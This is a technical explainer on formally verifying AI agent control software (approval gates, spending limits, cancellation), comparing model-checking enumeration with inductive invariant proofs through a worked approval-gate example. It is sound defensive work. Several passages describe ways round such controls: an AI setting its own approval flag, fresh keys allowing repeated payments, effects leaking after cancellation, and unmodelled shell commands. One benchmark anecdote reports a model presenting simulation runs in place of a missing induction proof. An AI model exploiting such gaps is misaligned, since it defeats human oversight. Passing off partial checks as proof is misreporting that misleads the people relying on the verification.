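# Proving agent control software safe for all executions: inductive invariants versus enumeration

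## What enumeration and induction each establish

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending an email, changing a database record or making a payment. The agent runtime is the ordinary software that runs the agent and passes its actions to the outside world. An effect is an action visible outside the runtime. Agent control software is the part of the runtime that determines which effects may happen. Approval gates hold an action until a person agrees to it. Permission checks compare an action with a list of what the agent may do. Spending limits cap how much one agent, or several together, can spend. Cancellation and timeouts stop a run, which is one job an agent is working on.

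Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that none reliably stopped a paused, cancelled or timed-out run from having further effects. In five of them, an approval gate suspended only its own branch of the work, so an action in a neighbouring branch went ahead while the person was still deciding, and a rejection came too late to stop it.

Faults of this kind depend on the order of events, and even a small runtime allows a great many orders. Formal verification covers all of them by describing the software mathematically and checking a stated rule against that description. The two main ways to check the rule are enumeration and induction. Enumeration visits every state that a small version of the software can reach and looks for one that breaks the rule. Induction shows that the software starts in a good state and that no single step leads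 from a good state to a bad one.

### Rules about what must never happen

Khan expresses the guarantee behind a stop button as four rules. No gated effect of a run executes between the pause and the decision. A rejected effect never executes. Each effect executes at most once, even if the run resumes and repeats earlier work. After the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of that run occurs.

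All four are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every held request eventually gets an answer. Khan deliberately leaves that one out of the contract because it depends on the approver and the framework, and no gate can make a person reply. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) characterises both kinds of property formally and shows how to split a property into a safety part and a liveness part that are together equivalent to the original.

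*Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines a safety property as one for which every violating execution has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. For example, once an unapproved payment has gone out, nothing that happens afterwards makes the execution acceptable. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the answer may still come.

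This explains why the rules for a gate are mostly safety properties. A gate allows or blocks the next action using only the actions so far, with no access to future ones. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, identified which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution, and Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as only those policies that a safety property can describe. However, a gate that refuses everything satisfies all four of Khan's rules, so a safety proof does not show that the software is useful. Khan had to test that separately, by running an agent through retail tasks from an outside benchmark and confirming that the gate refused no legitimate write.

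### States, steps and invariants

A state is the values of all the variables at one moment. For SoundGate, the approval gate that Khan built as a repair, the state consists of the released effects, the effects waiting for a decision, the rejected effects and the cancelled runs. A step is one permitted change, such as a submission, a decision or a cancellation. An execution is a sequence of steps from a starting state, and a reachable state is one that occurs in some execution.

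Leslie Lamport's specification language TLA+ describes a system with two formulas. Init is true of the starting states. Next relates the state before a step to the state after it, with a prime marking the new values, so x′ = x + 2 means "the new x is the old x plus 2". TLA+ also permits steps in which nothing changes. These don't complicate proofs, because whatever was true of the state before such a step is still true after it.

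An invariant is a statement that is true in every reachable state. It must be about a single state, so it cannot mention past events. Widder and Moreira stress this restriction in *How to Write Inductive Invariants* because people find it unnatural. For example, "No payment went out without approval" is about the past. For it to be an invariant, the state must include a variable that records approvals, so that the statement can compare the list of payments with that record.

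The obvious way to check an invariant is to enumerate the states the model can reach. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, starts from the initial states and applies every possible step, recording each new state and checking the invariant on it, until it finds no new states. So that this finishes, the user normally limits the model to a finite instance, for example one with three runs and three requests. If TLC finds a state that breaks the invariant, it prints the path that led there. That path is an execution of the model, and testers can try it on the real software. The pipeline in *AgentRFC* (2026) replays such paths against live implementations of agent communication protocols.

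Induction works without the list. Write Safe for the rule and suppose that somebody has found a statement Inv for which three conditions hold, set out here as Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, has them:

1. Init ⇒ Inv. Every starting state satisfies Inv.
2. Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′. If a state satisfies Inv, then any step from it leads to a state that satisfies Inv.
3. Inv ⇒ Safe. Every state that satisfies Inv obeys the rule.

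A statement that meets the first two conditions is an inductive invariant. The argument is ordinary mathematical induction on the number of steps, as Surfing Complexity's *inductive invariants* (2018) explains. The first state of any execution satisfies Inv by condition 1. If the state after n steps satisfies Inv, then by condition 2 the state after n + 1 steps does too. Every reachable state therefore satisfies Inv and, by condition 3, is safe.

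Condition 2 applies to every state that satisfies Inv, whether or not the software can reach it. This removes the need to explore reachable states, but it also causes most of the difficulty.

### A number that is never 7

A system might have one variable, a whole number x, which starts at 0 and grows by 2 at each step. The rule is that x must never be 7.

- Init: x = 0
- Next: x′ = x + 2
- Safe: x ≠ 7

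The rule is true. Enumeration produces 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and each value passes, but there is always another to check. Had the rule been "x is never 8", the search would have found the violation after four steps. In general, if each state has finitely many successors, a search that visits states in order of distance from the start finds any violation in finite time, even when infinitely many states are reachable, as lecture notes from the University of Illinois show. If the rule is true and the system is infinite, the search never ends. Since x only grows, no value after 8 can break the rule, but establishing this takes an argument about the system that is not part of the search.

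Induction fails if the rule itself is used as Inv. Condition 1 holds because 0 is not 7, and Condition 3 holds trivially. Condition 2 requires that x + 2 ≠ 7 whenever x ≠ 7, which is false for x = 5. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction. Since x is never 5, the system has no fault here, but "x is not 7" is too weak a description of it for the induction to work. A rule can be true in every reachable state without being inductive, and Lamport remarks that the invariants people care about are seldom inductive.

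The remedy is strengthening, which means adding facts to the candidate until it is inductive. One could rule out 5 as well, but 3 steps to 5 and 1 steps to 3, so they must be ruled out too. If x is a non-negative integer, "x is none of 1, 3, 5, 7" is inductive, because only −1 would step to 1. If x can be negative, one must also rule out −1, −3, −5 and so on without end. Adding the fact that x is even is better, because it rules out all these values at once.

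1. The starting value 0 is even.
2. If x is even, then x = 2k for some whole number k, so x + 2 = 2(k + 1), which is even too.
3. 7 is odd, so an even x is not 7.

Those three lines cover executions of every length. *A Definitional Encoding of TLA in Isabelle/HOL* (Grov and Merz, 2011) uses the same system as its introductory example and gives a computer-checked proof that x is always even.

Evenness admits −4, which no execution reaches, but this does no harm. An inductive invariant that proves a rule must include every reachable state and exclude every unsafe one, but it can include any other states that make it easier to state. *Inductive Invariants* (Howell and Kapritsos, 2024) draws this as nested regions and notes that the set of reachable states is itself always inductive, so if a rule is true, some inductive set of states proves it. The hard part is writing a usable description of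 one. Because x only grows, "x is 0, 2, 4 or 6, or at least 8" also meets all three conditions.

A rule that holds in every reachable state can fail to be inductive even when the program has finitely many states. Surfing Complexity gives an example program that counts a number i down from 1 or 2, testing whether i is above 0 and subtracting 1 in separate steps. The program has six reachable states, and i is never negative in any of them. Yet "i is not negative" fails condition 2, because the rule holds in the unreachable state where i is 0 and the program is about to subtract, and the next step makes i −1. The rule becomes inductive if we add that i is above 0 whenever the program is between the test and the subtraction. A spending limit that checks the balance and then pays works the same way, and the fact to add is that the balance still covers the payment after the check. If a second agent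 can spend from the same balance between the check and the payment, that fact may not hold in every execution, and neither may the limit.

A failed induction means either that the rule is false or that the candidate invariant is too weak, and somebody has to examine the offending state to find out which. A violation found by enumeration shows that the rule is false in the model, because every reported path starts from an initial state.

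### Length, number and size

"All executions" can be unbounded in three separate ways. Executions can be arbitrarily long, as when an agent works for weeks. There can be any number of objects, such as agents, runs, requests and messages. Data values can be arbitrarily large, such as an amount of money or x in the toy system. A claim that some software is "verified" often covers only one of these.

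If TLC checks every reachable state of a finite instance and finds no violation, no execution of that instance can violate the checked properties, however long it runs, because it can only visit states that passed. Khan ran TLC on SoundGate with four runs and three keys, where a key names one effect within a run. TLC visited 74,805,201 distinct states in about 29 minutes and found no violation. This result covers executions of any length with four runs and three keys, but not executions with a fifth run.

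TLC cannot pick a number from an infinite set, so data values need their own limit. *Model Checkers*, part of the documentation for Quint, a specification language related to TLA+, suggests a short list such as 1, 2, 100 and 999 for an amount. The limit can hide a violation. With the toy system capped at 6, enumeration finishes with no violation, but it would do the same if the step were + 1, even though the uncapped system would then reach 7.

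Bounded model checking limits the length of executions as well. It writes all executions of up to k steps as one large formula, then uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of constraints true, to search for a violation. Apalache, a model checker for TLA+, does this with the solver Z3. Since the solver reasons about numbers without listing them, Apalache can handle ranges that TLC cannot. In the Quint documentation's example, x starts at 0 and grows by 1, and the rule is that x is never 2. The check passes with a limit of one step, but with two steps the solver returns the sequence 0, 1, 2. Apalache's default limit is ten steps, and its manual, *Running the Tool*, warns that the method may miss a fault that takes longer to appear. On the toy system, ten steps reach only x = 20, so a false rule such as "x is never 100" would pass.

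A check to depth k is complete if no reachable state lies more than k steps from the start. TU Graz's *SAT-Based Model Checking* calls such a k a completeness threshold, and the simple ways to estimate it give very large values.

Induction always removes the limit on execution length. Whether it removes the other two limits depends on how one checks condition 2. Practical Alloy's *Inductive invariants*, a chapter on the modelling language Alloy, checks a file-sharing service with at most ten files and ten access tokens. Checking one invariant over executions of any length took a couple of minutes. Checking it by induction, which needs only pairs of successive states, took less than a second, but the result still holds only up to ten files and ten tokens. TLC can also check condition 2 by starting from every state that satisfies Inv, but the number of such states grows very quickly with the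 size of the model. For a locking algorithm with three processes and numbers from 0 to 4, Lamport counted about 1.6 × 10¹³ states to examine. The ordinary check of the same model took about ten minutes on a laptop.

Apalache does better on condition 2 because it has the solver check the whole condition as a single step from an arbitrary state that satisfies Inv. It still assumes that all data structures are finite, as TLA+'s *Apalache Symbolic Model Checker* notes. Covering any number of runs requires proving condition 2 without specifying the set of runs.

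| Check | Length of executions | Number of objects | Data values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLC exhausts a finite instance | any | fixed | a finite list |
| Apalache, bounded check | up to k steps | fixed | wide ranges |
| Apalache, inductive check | any | fixed | wide ranges |
| General proof of the three conditions | any | any | any |

### Tools for general proofs

TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, checks a proof about a TLA+ specification by breaking the proof into small obligations and passing each to automatic provers. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which uses an SMT solver to check code against conditions the programmer writes into it. The programmer must also supply the inductive invariants, according to lecture slides from Tel Aviv University. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. Lean is a proof assistant and programming language in which a small trusted program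 checks every step of a proof, whether about software or pure mathematics. Proof assistants require a great deal of expert work, but they produce a machine-checked claim that holds without any bound, according to course notes from the University of Washington.

In SoundGate, Khan applies both enumeration and proof to one TLA+ specification, which leaves the sets of runs and keys as parameters. TLC fills them in with small sets and enumerates the reachable states. TLAPS leaves them arbitrary, and it accepted all 68 obligations of a proof that the invariant is inductive, so the rules hold in the model for any number of runs and keys. Many projects stop after enumeration. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents, reports model checking for a configuration with one agent and no concurrent actions. It lists the unbounded TLAPS proof as its main future work,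 expected to take several months.

Evidence that a property is an invariant does not show that it is inductive, though the two are easy to confuse. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that has AI models write TLAPS proofs about real systems, includes an example. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, proposed an invariant for serializable snapshot isolation, a method that databases use to keep simultaneous transactions from interfering with one another. Astra proved conditions 1 and 3 but wrote no proof for condition 2. Instead, it had TLC simulate executions from the initial states of a small model, where the invariant always held. In the toy system, "x is not 7" would pass the same test, because simulations from 0 never reach x = 5, the state where condition 2 fails.

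Even a finished proof covers only the steps written into the model. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), on spending limits that agents share and pass on to one another, is unusually explicit about this. Its inductive proofs establish the spending rule for the mathematical system of steps, its TLC runs establish it for the declared sizes and fault schedules, and neither shows that the database keeps what it has stored. If the real runtime retries a payment in the background, outside the gateway that enforces the limit, and the model has no step for the retry, the theorem does not apply to that deployment.

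## Modelling the runtime and stating the property

Before any checking can start, someone has to model the runtime by finding the point where effects leave it, listing the variables that determine what may leave, writing each permitted change with its condition, and stating the rule in terms of those variables. SoundGate, Khan's repair for approval gates that let effects through, is small enough to show the whole process.

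### Where effects leave

To send an e-mail, the AI proposes it, the framework schedules the call, a tool prepares the message and a mail server accepts it. A rule against sending e-mail before approval must specify which of these stages counts as sending. Khan uses the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. For an e-mail this is the handover for delivery, and for a payment it is the request that captures the money. An agent can therefore prepare and submit an e-mail while a person is still deciding, and a cancelled thread can keep computing, without breaking any rule.

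The gate sits just before the commit point. A wrapper of about twenty lines around each tool submits the effect to the gate and performs it only if the gate returns RELEASE. The model records the gate's decisions but not the sending of e-mails, which leaves a small gap. If a cancellation arrives after the gate has returned RELEASE but before the wrapper has sent the e-mail, the e-mail still goes out. Khan lists effects already in flight among the things the gate cannot recall. To check the stronger rule that no e-mail goes out after a cancellation, a modeller would have to add a separate step for sending, and would then find that the rule is false.

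Some actions commit in stages. A payment service may first authorise an amount and later capture it, and both requests have consequences outside the runtime. Khan treats each stage as an effect with its own decision. If a person approves the authorisation and rejects the capture, the authorisation stands, and other software is responsible for undoing it.

All of this assumes that every effect passes through the gate, a condition known as complete mediation.

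### What the gate has to remember

A variable belongs in the model if it affects the gate's answer or appears in the rule. The length of the pause, the wording of the e-mail and the AI's reasoning do neither, so the model omits them.

SoundGate identifies an effect by the pair (run, key). The key, which might stand for the refund on a particular order, has to stay the same when the framework repeats earlier work. The state consists of five sets:

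- **pending**: identities waiting for a decision
- **released**: identities that have received RELEASE
- **rejected**: identities that a person has turned down
- **cancelled**: runs that somebody has stopped
- **closed**: runs that have ended and whose records the gate has deleted

The key alone would not be enough, because if two runs used the same key, a rejection in one would block the effect in the other, and the second run's held effect would silently replace the first's. Khan keeps both cases as regression tests. The closed set lets the gate delete a run's records of released and rejected effects, which would otherwise accumulate in memory for as long as the gate runs. Deleting them is safe only because the gate refuses everything that arrives from a closed run.

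A rule about a total needs a state variable for that total. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), Pandey, Jain and colleagues gave an agent running Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every individual action was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure prevented all the failures and blocked none of the harmless runs. Similarly, the state for a shared spending limit must include the amount already spent, because a payment can be acceptable by itself and still push the total over the limit.

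### Actions and guards

An action is a kind of step. Its guard is the condition under which it can happen, and its update gives the new values of the variables. The simplified gate has four actions:

```
Submit(run, key, needsApproval):
    if run is in cancelled or closed:     REFUSED
    if (run, key) is in released:         REFUSED
    if (run, key) is in rejected:         REFUSED
    if (run, key) is in pending:          HELD
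    if needsApproval:
        add (run, key) to pending;        HELD
    otherwise:
        add (run, key) to released;       RELEASE

Decide(run, key, approved):
    if run is in cancelled or closed:     REFUSED
    if (run, key) is not in pending:      REFUSED
    remove (run, key) from pending
    if approved:
        add (run, key) to released;       RELEASE
    otherwise:
        add (run, key) to rejected;       REFUSED

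Cancel(run):
    add run to cancelled
    remove all of the run's identities from pending

Close(run):
    add run to closed
    remove all of the run's identities from pending, released and rejected
```

In TLA+, each path through this pseudocode becomes a formula. The path on which Submit releases an effect immediately is:

```
r ∉ cancelled ∪ closed
∧ ⟨r, k⟩ ∉ released ∪ rejected ∪ pending
∧ ¬needsApproval
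∧ released′ = released ∪ {⟨r, k⟩}
∧ the other four sets stay the same
```

The first three lines are the guard and the last two are the update. A refusal leaves all five sets as they were.

Suppose run 7 submits a refund that needs approval. The gate returns HELD, and a person rejects the refund. The framework then resumes the run, repeats earlier work and submits the refund again. The gate returns REFUSED because `(7, refund)` is in `rejected`. Someone then cancels the run, but a thread that is still running submits a report that needs no approval. The gate refuses that too, because 7 is in `cancelled`.

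The check for pending identities in Submit prevents a fault found in an early version of SoundGate. If an agent submitted an effect that needed approval and then submitted it again with approval switched off, the gate released it but left the old entry in pending. A later approval then released it a second time. Khan found the fault with randomised tests.

Each of the four actions is a single step in the model. This matches the real gate, which holds a lock while it handles a request, so no other request can come between a check and the update that follows. A spending limit that reads the balance and writes the new one in separate database operations needs two steps in the model. With only one, the model would omit the executions in which two agents both read the old balance.

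### A caller that can do anything

The guards describe what the gate checks. They contain no assumption about what an agent is likely to request, and the formula for the whole system adds none:

```
Next = for some run r, key k and truth value b:
       Submit(r, k, b) or Decide(r, k, b) or Cancel(r) or Close(r)
```

Any of the four actions can happen at any moment, with any arguments. This is the arbitrary-caller model, which the literature calls havoc. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies it in Dafny by representing the AI as a procedure with a return type and no body. Dafny can assume only that the result has type Action, so it accepts the proof only if the surrounding software behaves correctly for every value of that type. The proof therefore covers every sequence of actions the AI could produce, even if its output is random.

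The result therefore doesn't depend on how a company trained the AI, how capable it is or what it is trying to achieve. A test, by contrast, gives evidence only about the inputs somebody tried.

The arbitrary caller represents the agent framework as well as the AI. When a framework repeats a step, lets a neighbouring branch continue during a pause or leaves a thread running after a timeout, the gate receives another Submit. The proof covers these cases without a model of the framework's scheduler, which is the part that failed in Khan's tests.

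Khan's model treats human decisions the same way. Decide can happen at any time, with either answer, so the proof still applies if software makes some of the decisions. Khan added a program that rejects any request waiting more than half a second, and this needed no new proof because the model already permitted its rejections. The drawback is that an impostor's approval counts as a real one. SoundGate addresses this outside the model by requiring a cryptographic tag that only the holder of a secret can produce.

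Other recent work draws the same boundary. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) models only the structured tool calls that the AI emits and assumes that the runtime can intercept each one. It also records effects that scripts cause directly, since a permitted call can start a program that does more. *PerMIT* (2026) proves theorems in Lean about protecting an agent's long-term memory. The theorems hold for any strategy of the language model and any attacker, and the attacker can supply every tool output.

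The strength of such a proof depends on the interface. Suppose the AI can act only through pay(account, amount). The amount is a number in the model, so a guard can compare it with a limit, and the proof covers every payment the AI can express. If the AI can also call shell(command), where the command is any text, the model contains a string and no account or amount. One can still prove that no command runs without approval, or that every command is on a list of permitted strings. But proving a rule about payments would also require a model of what each command does, including the shell and every program it can start. Moon and Varshney conclude that a narrow set of actions gives a strong guarantee, while a general shell reduces it to whatever is true of the shell itself.

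### The four properties

Khan's four rules become statements about single steps, where "releases" means that the gate answers RELEASE.

| Property | What must hold of every step |
|---|---|
| Held until decided | Submit never releases an effect that needs approval or is already pending. Only an approving Decide releases a pending identity. |
| Rejected means never released | No step releases an identity that is in rejected or whose run is in closed. |
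| Released at most once | No step releases an identity that is in released or whose run is in closed. |
| Nothing released after cancellation | No step releases an identity whose run is in cancelled. |

Moon and Varshney write rules of this kind as a condition on the state before a step, the action, the resulting event and the state after the step. To fit these rules to the three conditions for an inductive invariant, we can define a state as safe if no step from it breaks a rule. For example, a state with an identity in both pending and released is unsafe, because an approval would release that identity again.

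The table covers only the current contents of the sets, but the rules are meant to apply to the whole past. The current contents are enough because an identity stays in released or rejected until its run closes, and no action removes a run from closed or cancelled. Any identity that was ever rejected is therefore either still in rejected or belongs to a closed run. The same reasoning applies to the rule against releasing an effect twice.

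The properties also depend on who supplies the arguments. If the AI could set needsApproval, it could always set it to false, and the gate would release everything without breaking any of the four rules. The flag therefore has to come from configuration that the AI cannot change, such as a fixed list of tools that need approval. Even then, a hold applies to one effect, not the whole run, so another branch can still send an e-mail if the configuration does not require approval for it.

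Keys need similar care. "Released at most once" applies to each key, so if each attempt at the same payment gets a fresh key, the gate treats the attempts as different effects and can release them all. Khan recommends that the deployment name the effect in its own code or compute the key from the call's arguments. Both methods give the same key when a framework repeats a step, but identifiers issued by the framework may change. Using one key for two different payments is also a mistake, but it is easier to notice because the gate refuses the second payment.

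### What does not fit

Rules about which actions may happen, with which arguments and in which order, fit this form well. Moon and Varshney's examples include sending data to a destination that is not on a list, deleting files and making irreversible payments. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for systems in which one agent hands parts of a job to others. Two of its safety properties are that a part starts only if the plan contains it, and that it starts only after the parts it depends on have finished. To express both, the state only has to record the plan and which parts have finished.

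Their list also requires that every user request eventually gets a response, which is a liveness property. This is false under an arbitrary caller, because nothing forces the caller or the approver to act. *TLA-Verus* (2026) explains the usual remedy, a fairness assumption, which excludes executions where nothing happens or irrelevant events repeat forever. For an approval gate, that means assuming the person eventually answers. Liveness also needs a different kind of proof from the three conditions, and *TLA-Verus* notes that TLAPS gives it only limited support.

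A deadline can turn part of the problem into a safety property. If the model has a clock, "no request waits longer than an hour" is one, because a single overdue request violates it permanently. Proving it requires assuming that the program enforcing the deadline is running. If Khan's automatic rejecter crashes, requests stay held, so nothing dangerous goes out but nobody gets an answer.

Information flow is a harder case because a violation shows up only when two executions are compared. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that schedules meetings and may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one execution, an ordinary meeting fills a slot and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, a confidential interview fills the same slot and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. Both times were free in both executions, so each offer is acceptable by itself, but the choice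 between them depends on the secret. The rule is that two executions with the same request and the same free times must offer the same slots. This rule is a form of noninterference, which is a hyperproperty, a property of sets of executions.

No check on single executions can enforce this rule exactly. Any execution agrees with itself, so each one satisfies the rule on its own. A monitor that checks single executions without ever raising a false alarm can therefore never raise an alarm. Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as judges of such executions. Given one action at a time, eight models never blocked the violation in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked it three times. Given both executions together, eight caught it every time and the other caught it 17 times.

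Self-composition makes it possible to state the rule as an invariant. The modeller runs two copies of the system side by side, with the same permitted inputs and different secrets, and checks that their outputs agree, which is a property of a single state of the combined system. The invariant fails if an arbitrary caller can see the secret, because the caller can choose its output accordingly. The design therefore has to keep the secret from whatever produces the output. *PerMIT* does this by computing its protected language model's input from approved memory alone. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves noninterference in Lean for a whole language for writing agents, and its statement is probabilistic because a language model's output is random. A designer can also accept a stricter rule about single executions, such as blocking all messages once the agent has read anything confidential, but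 this blocks many legitimate messages.

A property of this form cannot cover whether what the AI writes is true. A guard can check that an e-mail's recipient is on a list, because the recipient is an argument with a finite set of permitted values, but it cannot check that the e-mail describes a customer's complaint accurately, because neither the action nor the state contains what happened. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation for this reason. An approval gate leaves this check to a person. The proof guarantees that a rejection will stop the e-mail, but the person still has to notice the error.

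## Enumerating a finite instance

The smallest instance of the approval gate has one run and one key, and a person can search it by hand.

### How the search works

TLC searches breadth first, visiting every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. According to *TLC Model Checker*, a short guide to the tool, TLC stores a queue of states it has found but not yet explored, a set of fingerprints representing all the states found so far, and a record of which state each new one came from. A fingerprint is a 64-bit number that TLC computes from a state's contents.

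TLC repeatedly takes the state at the front of the queue and applies every action to it, with every possible choice of arguments. It computes the fingerprint of each resulting state and looks for it in the set. If the fingerprint is already there, TLC drops the state. Otherwise it checks the invariant, adds the fingerprint to the set and puts the state at the back of the queue. The search ends when the invariant fails or the queue is empty.

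With one run and one key, TLC tries six steps from each state: Submit with or without approval needed, Decide with yes or no, Cancel, and Close. Starting from a gate that has received nothing, it finds nine states.

| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing submitted |
| 1 | effect pending; effect released; run cancelled; run closed |
| 2 | effect rejected; effect released and run cancelled; run cancelled and closed |
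| 3 | effect rejected and run cancelled |

No step from the last of these leads to a new state, so the queue empties. TLC has tried 54 steps to find nine states, because most steps lead to a state it has already found and every refusal leaves the gate unchanged.

An early version of SoundGate failed this kind of search. TLC found that when a person rejected an effect the gate had already released, the gate recorded it as rejected too. This takes two steps, submitting an effect that needs no approval and then rejecting it, and it breaks the invariant that no effect is both released and rejected. When TLC reaches the violation, it stops and follows the links back to the start to give the developer the whole path. TLC visits nearer states first, so it reports a shortest path to a violation, although with several threads sharing the queue the path is sometimes slightly longer. Khan's earlier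 randomised tests of the gate had missed this fault.

Faults in a shared spending limit usually take longer paths to reach. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* gives an example. A grant covers two payments, and a coordinator gives one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. A's controller stops waiting, assumes A is dead and returns its share to the pool, and B spends it. Then A's payment goes through, making three payments under a grant for two. Each worker's own record looks correct throughout. The paper's protocol avoids this by keeping the amount charged until somebody establishes whether the payment went through, and its TLA+ checks flag a version that refunds on timeout.

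When TLC finds no violation, it prints how many states it generated, how many were distinct and how many remain on the queue. The search is complete only if the queue is empty. *Pramana* (2026), a protocol for verifying the claims that agents pass on to people, has three small models with 38,563 distinct states between them, and each search ended with an empty queue. A larger model had passed 166 million states without a violation when the computer ran out of capacity. Since TLC works outwards from the initial states, that unfinished search covers only the states it reached, which is roughly every execution up to some length.

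### Counting the gate's states

Khan's search of four runs and three keys found 74,805,201 states, the most of the three searches. The other two found 729 states for two runs and two keys, and 804,357 for three runs and three keys. All three counts can be calculated from the pseudocode with simple arithmetic.

Take a single run with K keys. While the run is open, each key has one of four statuses: untouched, pending, released or rejected. That gives 4^K states. Cancelling a run removes its pending effects, so each key of a cancelled run has only three possible statuses, which gives 3^K. Closing a run deletes everything about its keys and leaves only the fact of whether somebody also cancelled it, which gives 2 more. No action on one run changes another, so with R runs the counts multiply:

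```
(4^K + 3^K + 2)^R
```

| Runs | Keys | States of one run | States of the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 3 | 93 | 804,357 |
| 4 | 3 | 93 | 74,805,201 |
| 5 | 3 | 93 | 6,956,883,693 |
| 4 | 4 | 339 | 13,206,836,241 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,107,627 | about 2.8 × 10⁶⁰ |

The formula gives Khan's three counts exactly. From any state, each run allows four steps per key (Submit and Decide, each in two forms) plus two more, so four runs and three keys give 56 steps per state. Multiplying by 74,805,201 states gives 4.19 billion steps, which matches the 4.2 billion that Khan reports TLC generated in its 29-minute search on 16 threads.

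Adding a fifth run multiplies the number of states by 93, with 70 steps from each. At the same speed, the search would take about 56 hours, and the fingerprints alone would fill 56 gigabytes. It would probably take longer, because TLC slows down sharply once the fingerprints no longer fit in memory. Adding a fourth key instead would enlarge the search even more.

Ten runs with ten keys each is a modest workload for a company that uses agents, but no computer could search all its states. TLC has only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible fingerprints, so it could not distinguish most of the states. Khan's TLAPS proof covers this instance and all others.

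Fingerprints cause a small problem in smaller searches too. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already explored and skips it, along with any states reachable only through it. McCauliff (2019), in *Fingerprint collision probability?*, asked on the TLA+ mailing list whether this was worth worrying about. Markus Kuppe, who works on TLC, replied that the tool prints two estimates of the collision risk. One is d × (g − d) / 2⁶⁴, where d is the number of distinct states and g the number generated. The other is based on how close together the actual fingerprints are.

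For Khan's largest run, the formula gives about 0.017. Khan reports 0.0018, which may be the other estimate. Either way, TLC very probably skipped nothing, and even a skipped state would hide a violation only if no other path led to the violation. Kuppe advises anyone still worried to rerun the search with a different fingerprint function. A fifth run, however, has seven billion states, and two of them would more likely than not share a fingerprint.

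### Symmetry and the order of steps

Many of these states differ only in their labels. For example, the gate treats a state where run 1 is cancelled and run 2 is open the same as one where their statuses are swapped. Symmetry reduction keeps one state from each group of equivalent states. The user declares which sets contain interchangeable elements, as *Pramana* does for its agents, claims, sources and verifiers.

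With four runs and three keys, treating the runs as interchangeable reduces the number of states from 74,805,201 to 3,321,960. Treating the keys as interchangeable too leaves 574,129, about 1/130 of the original number. Running time falls by a smaller factor because TLC has to compare the 144 relabellings of each state to recognise which states match.

Symmetry can divide the state count by at most the number of relabellings. For ten runs and ten keys that is about 1.3 × 10¹³, which still leaves more than 10⁴⁷ states. On the gate, symmetry between runs lets the search handle about one more run, since five runs then have about 64 million states. TLC also relies on the user to declare the symmetry correctly. If the specification gives one run special rights, say because it belongs to an administrator, treating all runs as interchangeable can make the search skip states that matter.

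Partial-order reduction uses the order of steps instead of the labels. Suppose ten agents each do one step of private work. The ten steps can happen in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 states. Every order ends in the same state, so a checker can follow just one, which passes through 11 states. This is safe only if the steps do not affect each other and the rule gives the same result in every intermediate state.

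The model checker SPIN has partial-order reduction built in, but TLC does not. The reduction would help a good deal with a model of agents that mostly compute on their own and occasionally exchange messages. It would help less with the gate, because almost every accepted step changes one of the sets that appear in the invariant.

### Many steps in one formula

The formula that a bounded model checker builds for k steps has a separate copy of the state variables for each moment, s₀ to sₖ:

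```
Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ Next(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)
∧ (¬Safe(s₀) ∨ ¬Safe(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬Safe(sₖ))
```

The first line requires the copies to form an execution. The second requires at least one of them to break the rule, so any solution the solver finds is a violation.

With one run and one key, the gate's state is five yes-or-no values: whether the effect is pending, released or rejected, and whether the run is cancelled or closed. For k = 2 the formula has three copies of this state, s₀, s₁ and s₂, so the solver has to choose 15 values and an action for each of the two steps. Given the early version of SoundGate, it would find a solution in which all five values are "no" in s₀, the effect is released in s₁, and it is both released and rejected in s₂. This is the path TLC found. With k = 1 the formula has no solution.

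If the formula has no solution, no execution of k steps or fewer breaks the rule, but a longer one might. A complete TLC search covers executions of any length within its instance.

The formula grows slowly with the instance. With four runs and three keys, each copy needs 44 yes-or-no values, so the 17 copies for 16 steps need 748, while TLC has to visit 74.8 million states. Solving the formula can still take very long because the solver may have to try very many combinations.

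Khan reports a search depth of 17 for that instance, counting the starting state, so every reachable state lies within 16 steps. That figure fits a gate that records a rejection even for an effect nobody has submitted. In the simplified pseudocode, an effect must be submitted before it can be rejected, and the farthest state is 28 steps away. Apalache's default of ten steps would leave part of the instance unexamined.

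But Khan learned the depth from the full enumeration, which a bounded check is meant to avoid. Without the enumeration, the check needs a general bound. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) includes one. A program that uses at most m bits of state is safe forever if and only if it is safe for 2^m steps, because a shortest path to a violation never visits the same state twice. For the gate's 44 bits, this bound is about 17.6 trillion steps.

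Bounded model checkers also work directly on program code, with a limit on how many times they follow each loop. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, a system in which AI agents prepare the checks and an existing tool runs them, usually CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. The agents write a contract for each function, stating what it requires of its callers and what it guarantees in return.

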